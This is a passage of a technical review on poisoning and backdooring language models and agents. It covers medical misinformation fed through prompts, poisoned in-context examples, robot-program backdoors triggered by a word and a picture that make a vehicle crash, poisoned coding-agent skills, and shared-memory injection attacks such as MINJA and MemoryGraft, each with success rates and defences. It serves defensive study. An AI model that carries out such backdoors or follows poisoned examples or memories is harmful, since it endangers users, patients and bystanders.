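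Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports hallucination rates from 50% to 82.7% across the models on 300 cases. A distilled version of DeepSeek had the highest rate, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was near the low end at 53%. The researchers then added one line to the prompt, a reminder that the information might be inaccurate. The last row of the table comes from a later test by the same group, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*.

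| Model | No warning | One-line warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 accepted the invented detail more often than GPT-4o without a warning, but much less often with one. GPT-5 could apparently recognize most of the fabrications but usually didn't do so unless warned. The warning might also make a model doubt real but rare diseases, which these rates don't measure. A fair test would include some of those diseases.

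Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, made no real difference. As with invented package names, the false answer is probably often the model's most likely one already.

Models seem to accept false medical facts in prompts partly because developers train them to be agreeable. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports a study in which models complied with illogical medical requests although they had the information to challenge them. Targeted training improved their responses. But developers also want a model to rely on its prompt, because a doctor who pastes in a patient's record expects the answer to follow from it. When a model repeats an invented diagnosis from the prompt and elaborates on it, only the elaboration goes beyond the prompt, so software that compares the answer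 with the prompt would not flag the diagnosis.

### False claims in official language

A larger study by the Mount Sinai group and its collaborators, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, used false claims that sound like ordinary medical advice. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports more than 3.4 million runs across 20 models. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, and the team also used simulated cases and health rumours from public forums. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted the inserted recommendation about cold milk.

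The models accepted nearly a third of the false claims overall and nearly half of those in discharge notes, but a much smaller share of those in forum rumours. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Acceptance fell to about one in eight when a claim was presented as popular, perhaps because training has made models less likely to accept that argument, and rose when the claim came with an appeal to authority.

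This rate of one third is half the average in the 2025 study, but the difference is weak evidence of progress. In the 2026 study, even the neutral prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated information, so every run included something like the one-line warning. The claims were also different, and a model can miss bad advice about milk for different reasons than it misses a made-up disease.

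Warnings work less well when the prompt contains detailed evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about treatments, each with reports of the clinical trials that answer it. They replaced the treatment throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medicine, a household object or a poison. Nine models mostly drew the conclusion that the trials supported for the real treatment. One model, told that a trial had used a SIM card, suggested that the term might mean a flat, absorbable material. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, swapping in a false treatment raised no model's rate of "uncertain" answers by more than 13 percentage points on average. Medical fine-tuning did not help the one specialist model tested.

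### Telling the two apart

Mo and colleagues also ran the basic test for finding the source of a false claim by asking each question both with and without the trial reports. Without the reports, the models' answers more often expressed uncertainty about the false treatments, so the reports had produced much of the confidence. A hospital could test the cold milk claim in the same way by opening a new session, turning off web search and stored memory, and asking, without mentioning milk, how to treat bleeding from oesophagitis. The table shows the result to expect from each cause.

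| Test | Belief learned from poisoned training data | Claim induced by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again without the suspect material | The claim tends to come back | The claim usually disappears |
| Put a different invented detail in the prompt | No reason to expect the same error | The model often accepts the new detail too |
| Warn that the prompt may contain errors | Little change expected | Acceptance often falls |
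| Ask a model trained without the suspect documents | The claim becomes rarer | That model may make the same mistake |

A claim that comes back in the first test may have a cause other than poisoning. The model could have learned an honest mistake from an old textbook, or it could have made the claim up, since invented claims can be as repeatable as invented package names. Only the last test or a search of the training data connects the claim to particular documents, and a hospital that rents a model usually can't do either.

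Web search also makes it harder to tell where a model got a false fact, as the case of bixonimania shows. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented this eye condition with her team and planted it online in early 2024, in two blog posts and two preprints. One of the preprints stated that the whole paper was made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, so their prompts may have induced the answer. Others had only described discoloured eyelids, so the name must have come from training or from a live search. Search is the likelier source, because a few weeks is very little time for new text to get into a finished model. Repeating the questions with search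 turned off would have tested this.

### Beliefs that a direct question misses

A damaged model can also pass the first test. Tian and Rizoiu demonstrated this with false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a game that turns a model's knowledge into a decision. The game uses eight city cards. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cards contains the capital, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers, which is still the right card if one answer is wrong.

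After training on 1,000 false statements about each country, eight models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. In the game, they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. The difference between the direct questions and the game arises partly because the rule allows a single error, but even on individual yes-or-no questions the effect was weaker than expected from the direct questions.

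The opposite case, where a poisoned model still answers correctly, is more worrying for anyone auditing it. At half that dose, two small models still gave the right capital for 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. Yet those combinations accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the right capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the larger. The poison had weakened the models' tendency to choose the right capital over the false one, but had not reversed it.

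Checking for one detail can also miss a false story. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

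Removing a learned falsehood is harder than warning a model about its prompt. Further training on unrelated text left the false capitals in place. After training on the correct capitals, models whose original training had replaced true statements with false ones preferred the right capital in direct answers at least 96.4% of the time. In the game, however, these models picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while clean models given the same correction picked it 88.4% of the time. Corrected models whose original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones picked it 82.7% of the time. These results come from three runs of one model, so they do not prove that repair fails in general, but they are a reason to test a repaired model on real tasks.

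### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues' defence checks the model's answer, so it can be used without knowing where a falsehood came from. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". Software extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each one as a triplet. It then looks for each triplet in the graph, allowing for synonyms, and flags the answer if any claim has no match.

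The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts its precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, at 81.3%. The review also gives an F1 score, which combines the two measures, of 85.7%. With a recall of 91.9%, that score implies a precision of

0.857 × 0.919 / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.803, or 80.3%,

so one of the review's figures is probably a misprint. As with data filters, the base rate matters more than this difference. If half the test passages were harmful, a precision of 80.3% means that the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a hospital where 10 answers in 1,000 were harmful, the same check would catch nine of them and flag about 223 harmless answers as well. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, make a related point about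 counting errors: an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol both count as one hallucination, but a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. A hospital could reduce the load by checking only the claims that would change a patient's treatment.

The graph's coverage also limits the check. If the graph lacks a drug approved last month, the check flags correct advice about it, and if the graph still lists a treatment that doctors have abandoned, the check passes outdated advice. Triplets also leave out much of what makes medical advice safe, such as the dose, the patient's age and the order of treatments, so an answer can match the graph and still be dangerous. The graph may also be open to attack, since developers often build such graphs from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigates whether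 somebody could corrupt such a graph with text from a language model.

This check can't distinguish bixonimania from a genuine disease first described last week, because neither is in the graph. A system can still block a claim that contradicts an entry and send a claim with no entry to a clinician, who can look for the original research and read it.

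## Poisoned demonstrations in the prompt

A corrupted demonstration can mislead a model about how to do a whole task, whereas an invented disease in a patient's record misleads it about one fact. Developers often send the same set of examples with every request, or copy a set from a public template, so one bad edit can affect everyone who uses the product. The attacker needs no access to the model's training data or weights. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) notes that users may not control the examples in agent systems and shared prompt templates.

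The early experiments described here used text classification, such as labelling a film review positive or negative after reading a few labelled reviews, and did not involve agents. Classification is easy to score, and later attacks on robots and coding agents rely on the same mechanism.

### Small edits that lower accuracy

One account of in-context learning has two steps: the model infers the task from the examples, then applies it to the new input. As a formula, the probability of an answer y to an input x, given examples S, is

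P(y | x, S) = sum over possible tasks θ of P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | S).

The last term measures how strongly the examples point to each task, and an attacker can change it by editing the examples.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, targeted the hidden states, where earlier research suggests a model stores this inference. These are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for the last token of the prompt. When they added random noise to these numbers in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, its accuracy on film reviews fell. It fell further when they added noise to every layer instead of one.

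An outsider can change the hidden states of someone else's model only indirectly, by altering the text that produces them. The ICLPoison attack does this by making small edits to the examples in the prompt while leaving their labels unchanged. The attacker tests edits on a model they control, compares the hidden states before and after, and favors edits that cause a large change even in the least affected layer. Each example gets at most five synonym substitutions, five replaced characters or five tokens added at the end.

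He et al. had the victim draw five examples at random from a dataset. The table shows accuracy on film reviews after the attacker edited the whole dataset.

| Model | Clean examples | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 82.3% |

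Guessing would score about 50% here, so Llama-2-7B, at 18.5%, must have chosen the wrong label more often than the right one or answered with something other than a label. Random labels, which make about half the examples false, lowered the score far less.

He and colleagues couldn't see the hidden states of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they prepared the edits on Llama-2-7B. Averaged over five datasets, each kind of edit lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 11 to 14. The losses may be smaller because these models are stronger, or only because the edits were made for a different model.

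An attacker would rarely control the whole dataset. When He and colleagues poisoned a tenth of it, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on film reviews fell by over 7%, and when they poisoned a fifth, it fell by 15%. With a tenth poisoned, a prompt with five random examples includes at least one poisoned one about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). If accuracy on the other prompts did not change, it fell by roughly 17% on the affected ones, usually because of a single edited review.

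As a defence, He and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the examples. This brought Llama-2-7B back to 80.2% after the extra-token attack, close to the 83.1% it scored with paraphrased clean examples, but to only 52.1% after the synonym attack. Paraphrasing removes meaningless tokens, but the effect of a synonym tends to survive because the synonym is part of the meaning.

### A trigger in correctly labelled examples

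A developer who measures accuracy would notice ICLPoison. ICLAttack, described in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), is harder to notice because its backdoor doesn't affect ordinary requests. The attacker adds a bland sentence about watching a film to some of the negative reviews among the examples, leaving every label correct. The model learns to associate the sentence with the negative label, and then calls a favourable review negative if it contains the sentence.

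In another version, the attacker changes the wording around the label and leaves the review unchanged. The user's text then needs no trigger, but the attacker must also control the template that wraps each new request.

Zhao and colleagues tested the added sentence on five models of the OPT family, with 1.3 to 30 billion weights. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 94.3% of the time on average. Accuracy on clean reviews was 91.7%, against 91.3% without poison, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. On the 6.7-billion-weight model, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with the sentence at the end of the text, but only 36.2% with it at the beginning and 19.8% with it at random positions.

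The attack mostly failed on stronger models. When Ren and colleagues repeated it on GPT-3.5, the success rate was 6.9% on film reviews and 5.6% on news articles. On GPT-4o, the rates were 7.2% and 11.8%. Some of those successes were probably ordinary mistakes, since GPT-4o also mislabelled 1.6% of the clean reviews and about 10% of the clean articles.

### Diluting the trigger with clean examples

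Ren and colleagues explain ICLAttack with a simplified version of the formula above, in which a poisoned set points to only two tasks, the developer's and the attacker's. Let R be the weight of the developer's task divided by the weight of the attacker's. Under some further assumptions, they prove that

attack success ≤ 1 / (R + 1).

Each clean example multiplies R by at least 1. Suppose R starts at 1/9, which allows a success rate of up to 90%, and each clean example multiplies it by 1.5. Six clean examples then raise R to about 1.27 and lower the maximum success rate to 44%.

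Some clean examples are more useful than others, however. A backdoored model does the developer's task whenever the trigger is absent, so an ordinary clean review fits both the developer's task and the attacker's and should barely change R. A favourable review that resembles the trigger sentence but is still labelled "positive" fits only the developer's task. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so ICLShield, Ren and colleagues' defence, chooses half of its added examples for their similarity to the suspect set. It chooses the other half for the model's confidence in the correct answer.

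The table shows ICLAttack on film reviews, with and without this defence.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 92.2% | 36.0% | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 93.3% | 33.1% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.6% | 17.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| OPT-66B | 100% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
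| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Most of the benefit came from adding clean examples. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, randomly chosen examples lowered the attack's success rate to about 45%, and careful selection lowered it by another nine points. The loss of accuracy varied widely. OPT-66B lost 19 points and remained vulnerable. On news articles, the accuracy of GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights, fell from 69.1% to 51.9%.

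An earlier method of this kind, defensive demonstrations, worked less well for Zhao and colleagues, lowering the average attack success rate only from 94.3% to 83.7%. On OPT-6.7B, the attack still succeeded 99.2% of the time against defensive demonstrations, compared with 30.4% against ICLShield, so the choice and number of added examples evidently matter.

ICLShield is also weaker against poisoned reasoning. The BadChain attack inserts a false step into the worked solutions of maths examples. Llama-3-8B copied the step in 98.3% of its answers without a defence and in 64.3% with ICLShield.

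ICLShield needs a trusted collection of labelled examples to choose from. A developer who has one could often use it instead of the suspect set. The defence makes more sense for someone who can add to a vendor's prompt but not replace it.

### Correct examples that do harm

ICLPoison and ICLAttack leave the labels unchanged, so checking whether each example has the right answer would catch neither. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that correctly labelled examples can also do harm without an attacker. They gave models 32 labelled film reviews and rewrote some to reverse the sentiment, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say". They changed the labels to match, so every example was still correct.

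With all 32 reviews rewritten, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the reviews with neutral facts, such as a statement about the sunrise, lowered accuracy only mildly. The models were therefore still classifying sentiment, but the rewritten reviews had changed how they classified it.

Qiu and colleagues call this a shift in contextual evidence. A model infers the task from the examples, but also what the inputs will look like and which words matter. If the label in many examples depends on a negation, the model may start reversing the labels it gives to plain reviews with similar wording.

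The effect shrinks in larger and newer models. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models tested hardly changed on film reviews. When the researchers gave models eight examples for hard logic problems, added distracting facts to the examples and shuffled the premises, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, and Qwen3.5-27B's only from 87.1% to 86.6%.

For detection, this means that neither correct labels nor lower accuracy settles whether somebody has tampered with a set. An honest developer could assemble a harmful one by accident. Qiu and colleagues recommend judging an example by its usefulness, which they define as

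usefulness = error rate without the example − error rate with it.

A negative value means the example does harm. For a set of eight, a developer would need nine test runs, one with the full set and one with each example left out. These runs could expose ICLPoison's edits, although several equally bad examples might hide one another's effect. They would not detect ICLAttack, because the test inputs don't contain the trigger and accuracy on them stays normal.

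### Robot programs with a hidden function

Some robots act on programs written by a language model, so poisoning the model's prompt can have physical consequences. The model receives a request such as "microwave the salmon", along with several example requests and their programs, and writes a short program that calls functions for walking, finding and grasping. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) poisoned half of the example programs.

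Their backdoor has two triggers, a word in the request and an object in the camera's view. When the request contains the word, the model adds a call to the attacker's function, which has an ordinary name and a plausible purpose. On a vehicle, for example, the function slows the vehicle down, as its name implies, but it also checks the camera for the object and, if the object is there, steers towards it and accelerates. If the word or the object is missing, the robot should behave normally.

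With eight poisoned examples drawn at random from the pool, the attack succeeded only 20.6% of the time on a task that asks about pairs of images. Liu and colleagues then had other language models judge and reword the requests in the examples over 20 rounds, without changing the programs, and the success rate rose to 90.5%.

They tested three systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and eight examples, four of them poisoned. ProgPrompt plans household chores in a simulated home, VoxPoser controls a simulated robot arm, and Visual Programming writes programs that answer questions about images or edit them. False activation is how often the model inserted the attacker's function when the request contained no trigger word.

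| System and task | Attack success | False activation | Normal performance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, household chores | 82.5% | 7.5% | 18% → 16% |
| VoxPoser, moving objects | 83.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% → 63.3% |
| Visual Programming, image pairs | 90.5% | 9.5% | 62.4% → 61.9% |
| Visual Programming, image questions | 86.6% | 7.1% | 50.5% → 48.8% |
| Visual Programming, image editing | 87.0% | 10.9% | 66.4% → 63.0% |
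| Visual Programming, tagging | 92.5% | 9.4% | 77.6% → 76.8% |

In the ProgPrompt test, the trigger words were "put", "give" and "set", and the trigger object was a blue phone, which the robot threw away. Many household requests contain one of those words, so the attack's stealth depended mostly on the object. ProgPrompt completed only 18% of its tasks before the attack, so its normal performance is a weak measure of stealth.

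Liu and colleagues also adapted ICLAttack to robot programs. On ProgPrompt, it succeeded 62.5% of the time but also inserted the function into 40% of programs for requests without a trigger word. They saw the same problem when they raised the share of poisoned examples in their own attack. With too few clean examples, the model starts to treat the function as part of every program.

Once a model has inferred the rule from the poisoned examples, a user can trigger the attack without typing the attacker's chosen word. In tests on a small vehicle, Liu and colleagues used "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully" in the examples, and success rates with those words ranged from 90% to 100%. "Slower" and "tardily", which were not in the examples, worked 85% and 75% of the time.

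### The vehicle trials

The small vehicle was a Jetbot, an open-source robot that the team drove around an indoor track. GPT-3.5-turbo received 12 examples, six of them poisoned. The trigger object was a picture of a dog in a helmet, placed beside the lane. With the picture present, the attack succeeded in 100% of lane-keeping trials, 90% of obstacle-avoidance trials and 95% of parking trials. Without it, the vehicle still failed in 20%, 25% and 25% of trials, respectively.

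The team then used a full-size vehicle running a test version of a commercial driving system in a closed test area. The driver asked it to go straight slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. The vehicle hit the box in 8 of 10 trials when an A4-sized picture of the dog was in view, and stopped every time when the picture was absent. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap, but with only ten trials, the true collision rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

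In the two trials without a collision, the camera failed to recognize the dog because of its distance and angle. The vehicle therefore crashed every time the camera detected the trigger. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle issued a warning and braked in the last half-second, too late for a human driver to react.

Liu and colleagues also tried other payloads. On the Jetbot, a function that photographed people's faces and sent the pictures to the attacker worked in 90% of trials, and one that switched off the motor worked in 82%. In Visual Programming, another function ran a needless image generator in the background and raised the time per task from 3.1 to 12.3 seconds.

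### Defences against the robot backdoor

Liu and colleagues tested defences applied to the examples and requests, the finished programs and the robot's behaviour. The last result in the table comes from the Jetbot, and the rest come from the image-pair task.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter for out-of-place words | Flagged 2 of 20 requests containing a trigger |
| Up to eight added clean examples | Attack success fell from 95.2% to 80.6% |
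| Retriever that selects relevant examples | 42% of selected examples were still poisoned, and the attack succeeded 87.6% of the time |
| Scanner for backdoored Python code | Detected 5% of 20 programs |
| Five developers reading the program | Flagged none of 20 |
| Developers who could also read the hidden function | Detected 65%, at 15.4 minutes per program |
| Monitor that stops the vehicle when its driving looks risky | Attack success fell from 95% to 25% |

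The word filter looks for words that make a sentence less natural. It has difficulty detecting the triggers in this task because they were colours such as "red" and "yellow", which are normal in a request about an image. A retriever also has difficulty excluding the poisoned examples, because it selects examples by their relevance to the request and the poisoned ones are relevant.

Adding eight clean examples halved the poisoned share of the examples in the prompt, from four in eight to four in sixteen, but the attack's success fell by only about 15 points. Ren and colleagues' theory may explain this. An example with a colour in the request and no harmful function in the program would contradict the attacker's rule, but a user who doesn't know the trigger could include one only by luck. Liu and colleagues suspect that more clean examples would help further, but the model's limit on prompt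 length prevented them from adding more than eight.

The scanner and the developers failed because the program looks fine: it follows the request and calls one extra function with a familiar name. The developers, who had three to five years of experience, started to catch the attack only when they could read that function's code. Even then they missed about a third, and checking 20 programs would take one person around five hours. Reviewing each function once, when someone installs it, would take much less work than reviewing every program that calls it.

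The driving monitor estimated how risky the vehicle's movements were and stopped the vehicle when the risk exceeded a threshold. It required no information about the examples, the trigger or the function. It also reduced the vehicle's normal performance by 10%. The monitor protects only against dangerous driving, so it would not detect a function that secretly sends photographs without changing how the vehicle drives.

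### What the attacker needs

The attack's greatest weakness is that the attacker must install the harmful function on the robot as well as poison the examples. Liu and colleagues imagine this happening during a routine software update. Somebody who can do that could instead put the same code into a function the robot already uses, without poisoning any examples. The poisoned examples mainly control which requests trigger the function.

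The attacker also has to keep the examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues describe infecting an online model through its context, or downloading a model, infecting it and releasing the copy on a lookalike website. But in-context learning doesn't change the weights, so the copy has no backdoor unless the attacker includes the poisoned prompt. In an online service, one customer's examples don't normally enter another customer's prompt. A realistic attacker would supply the prompt, for instance as the vendor of a robot-control service or the author of a popular template.

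The three models Liu and colleagues tested were GPT-3.5-turbo, Davinci-002 and an early version of Google's Gemini, all released by 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated the robot attack on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models resist ICLAttack and accidental harm better, but those tests used classification or reasoning problems. The robot attack succeeded most often on Gemini, at 94.3%, with a false activation rate of 19.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Gemini was better at learning from examples, which would make it better at learning from bad ones too.

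### Coding agents that copy their examples

The closest test on current models involves coding agents. A developer can extend such an agent with a skill, a package of instructions, scripts and sample code for one kind of task. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) hid harmful operations in the sample code and configuration templates of skills. The agent treats the samples as the proper way to do the job, copies them into its own code and runs the result, even though the text contains no instruction to do harm.

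Qu and colleagues generated 1,070 such skills and tested them on Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, using models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The poisoned samples got past the defences 11.6% to 33.5% of the time, depending on the combination of model and agent software. In the best-defended combination, skills that stated the harmful instruction openly never succeeded. Safety training has evidently made models more reliable at refusing suspicious instructions than at scrutinising sample code.

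The agent software matters as well as the model. When Qu and colleagues removed the software's protections, such as its limits on what the agent may do, one model carried out the harmful operation 11.3 times as often. Another hardly changed, presumably because its training already accounted for most of the samples it blocked.

The sample in this attack contains the harmful code, so the attacker does not have to install a separate function, which was the main weakness of the robot backdoor. However, this also leaves the code open to inspection. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, caught 90.7% of the poisoned skills, whereas the scanner in the robot study caught 5% of programs. About 27 of the 1,070 skills (2.5%) got past both static analysis and the models' safety training.

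These rates apply only once the agent has loaded the skill. How often an agent would load one is uncertain, but attackers do publish malicious skills. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026) cites a check of 98,380 skills from community registries that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a single campaign that uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to one marketplace. These totals cover malicious skills of every kind, so they don't show how often attackers use poisoned samples.

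### Protecting a fixed set of examples

Unlike a training corpus, a fixed set of examples is short enough for a person to read. Reviewing eight or even 32 examples takes minutes, and the developer has to repeat the review only when the set changes. The reviewer should look beyond the labels and compare the examples with one another. In ICLAttack, the same sentence recurs in several examples with the same label. In the robot attack, an unfamiliar function appears only in programs whose requests contain related words. A reviewer can see both patterns by comparing examples, although a longer set or a subtler trigger would make them easier to miss.

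A developer can also test for a suspected trigger. If a phrase recurs in the negative reviews, the developer can add it to a few dozen favourable ones and see whether the model's answers change. If the examples are programs, the developer can list every function they call and read the code of any unfamiliar ones. These tests complement the measurement of usefulness, which is meant to detect examples that harm ordinary requests.

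Once a set has passed review, a digital signature can protect it. The reviewer signs the file, and the agent refuses to load a version that doesn't match. Qu and colleagues note that skill descriptions currently enter an agent's prompt without this check. A signature would stop someone from editing an approved template, but not the attack they tested, in which the attacker publishes the skill. A valid signature on that skill would show only that it came from the attacker unaltered. Signing is therefore useful only if the developer also decides whose signatures to accept.

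Some developers could leave the examples out. On Qiu and colleagues' hard logic problems, Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% with no examples and 85.9% with eight clean ones, so removing them would prevent this attack without lowering its score. Qwen3.5-27B did better with examples, scoring 87.1% with them and 82.0% without. A developer can run this comparison before deciding whether to protect a set of examples. Reviewing and signing the set in advance is harder when an agent retrieves its examples from a store of past tasks, because the selection changes with each request.

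## Stored past tasks that return as poisoned examples

Many agents take their examples from records of their own earlier work. After a task, the agent saves the request and the reasoning and actions that followed. When a similar request arrives, software retrieves the closest records and adds them to the prompt as examples. A bookkeeping agent paying a vendor might see how it paid the same vendor last month and repeat the steps. If somebody tampered with last month's record, the new payment can go wrong, even when a different person asks for it.

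### How a record reaches a later prompt

To compare requests, the software converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity,

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The agent receives the k closest records, often three to five. The comparison usually covers only the requests, not the actions stored with them. A record of a fraudulent payment therefore ranks as high as a record of a correct one if both began with the same request.

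Some agents save every record, while others save only tasks that the agent or the user judged successful. User approval keeps out unintentional failures, but an attacker who is the user can approve their own poisoned records. Developers often let all users share one store, because an agent benefits from having many records to choose from.

### Write access and a trigger

AgentPoison requires the most of an attacker, who must be able to write to the store and also get a trigger phrase into the victim's request. To test it, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added 20 poisoned records to a driving planner's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 to a hospital-records agent's roughly 700 experiences. Each poisoned record paired an ordinary request containing the trigger with the attacker's chosen action, such as a sudden stop.

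The poisoned records have to be chosen for the prompt over thousands of others, so Chen and colleagues searched for a trigger that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The poisoned records lie in that region too, so they become the closest matches. Requests without the trigger land elsewhere and retrieve ordinary records, and the agents' accuracy on those requests fell by only 0.74% on average. The search used the embedding model's weights, but the triggers also worked on other embedding models, including one from OpenAI that is available only through an online service.

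In 81.2% of tests, every record the agent retrieved was poisoned. When that happened, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The intended harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests, but this figure may be too high. In one version of the hospital agent, built on Llama 3, every retrieved record was poisoned in 96.7% of tests. The agent then chose the attacker's action only 7.7% of the time, yet the harm occurred in 68.9% of its tests. This version handled only 32.8% of ordinary requests correctly before the attack, so some of the recorded harm was probably ordinary failure.

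Chen and colleagues report that less than 0.1% of the records were poisoned. That is true for the first two agents, but the third had 2 poisoned records in about 700, which is closer to 0.3%. The number of poisoned records matters less than the trigger. With a single poisoned record, retrieval still succeeded 62.0% of the time on average, but the attack should do nothing if the victim's request doesn't contain the trigger.

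### Ordinary requests to a shared agent

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that removes both requirements. The attacker needs only an account on an agent whose users share a memory store.

Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. If the attacker just asks about A, the agent looks up A and saves a harmless record. So the attacker adds a false explanation to the question, saying that A's data is now in B's file. The agent looks up B and saves what it did. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the explanation. The earlier records now serve as demonstrations, so the agent keeps looking up B even after the explanation is gone. The store then contains records in which normal-looking questions about A lead to B's data, and the agent is likely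 to retrieve them when a doctor asks about A.

The table shows how often the agent produced the malicious reasoning in response to the attacker's own requests (planting), and how often it later did so in response to a victim's requests.

| Agent and task | Model | Planting succeeded | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, switching patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, switching medicines | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
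| Online shopping, switching products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, switching products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, planting succeeded 98.2% of the time and the attack 76.8%. But the stores started almost empty, with four records for the hospital agent and none for the others, and the attacker's 10 or 15 requests were mixed with only 30 or 50 harmless ones.

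Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100. The success rate of the attack that switched patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate for the one that switched medicines fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the rate for the shopping attack hardly changed. They suggest that questions about different patients are short and look alike, so harmless records can displace the poisoned ones in the prompt. In the medicine and shopping tests, the harmless requests never mentioned the medicine or product under attack, so they were probably too different from the victim's request to displace the poisoned records.

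Giving each user a separate store would stop MINJA unless the attacker took over the victim's account. Screening requests worked less well. When GPT-4o looked for any potential risk, it flagged 123 of 135 attack requests to the hospital agent in the patient test, but also 34 of 50 harmless ones. On the shopping agent, it raised no false alarms but caught only 53 of 135 attacks.

### A file that writes the records

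In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) hid an attack in a README, the file of notes that usually accompanies a software project, so the attacker never has to talk to the agent. The notes describe an ordinary workflow and include a block of code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a memory store that mixes normal records with false success stories, in which the agent skipped a validation step or uploaded results to an outside server and everything went well. The attack needs no trigger, because the agent can retrieve one of these stories during any later task that resembles it.

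They tested the attack on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT, running GPT-4o. The agent searched its store by keywords and by embeddings and combined the results, so a poisoned record could reach the prompt through either search. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) reports that ten poisoned records in a store of 110 made up 48% of what the agent retrieved, about five times their share of the store. This figure measures retrieval, not what the agent did next.

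The attack assumes that the agent will run code it finds in a document. If so, an attacker could do damage immediately, without touching the memory. The false records mainly make the damage last, since they affect later sessions and other users until somebody clears the memory.

### Were the attackers realistic?

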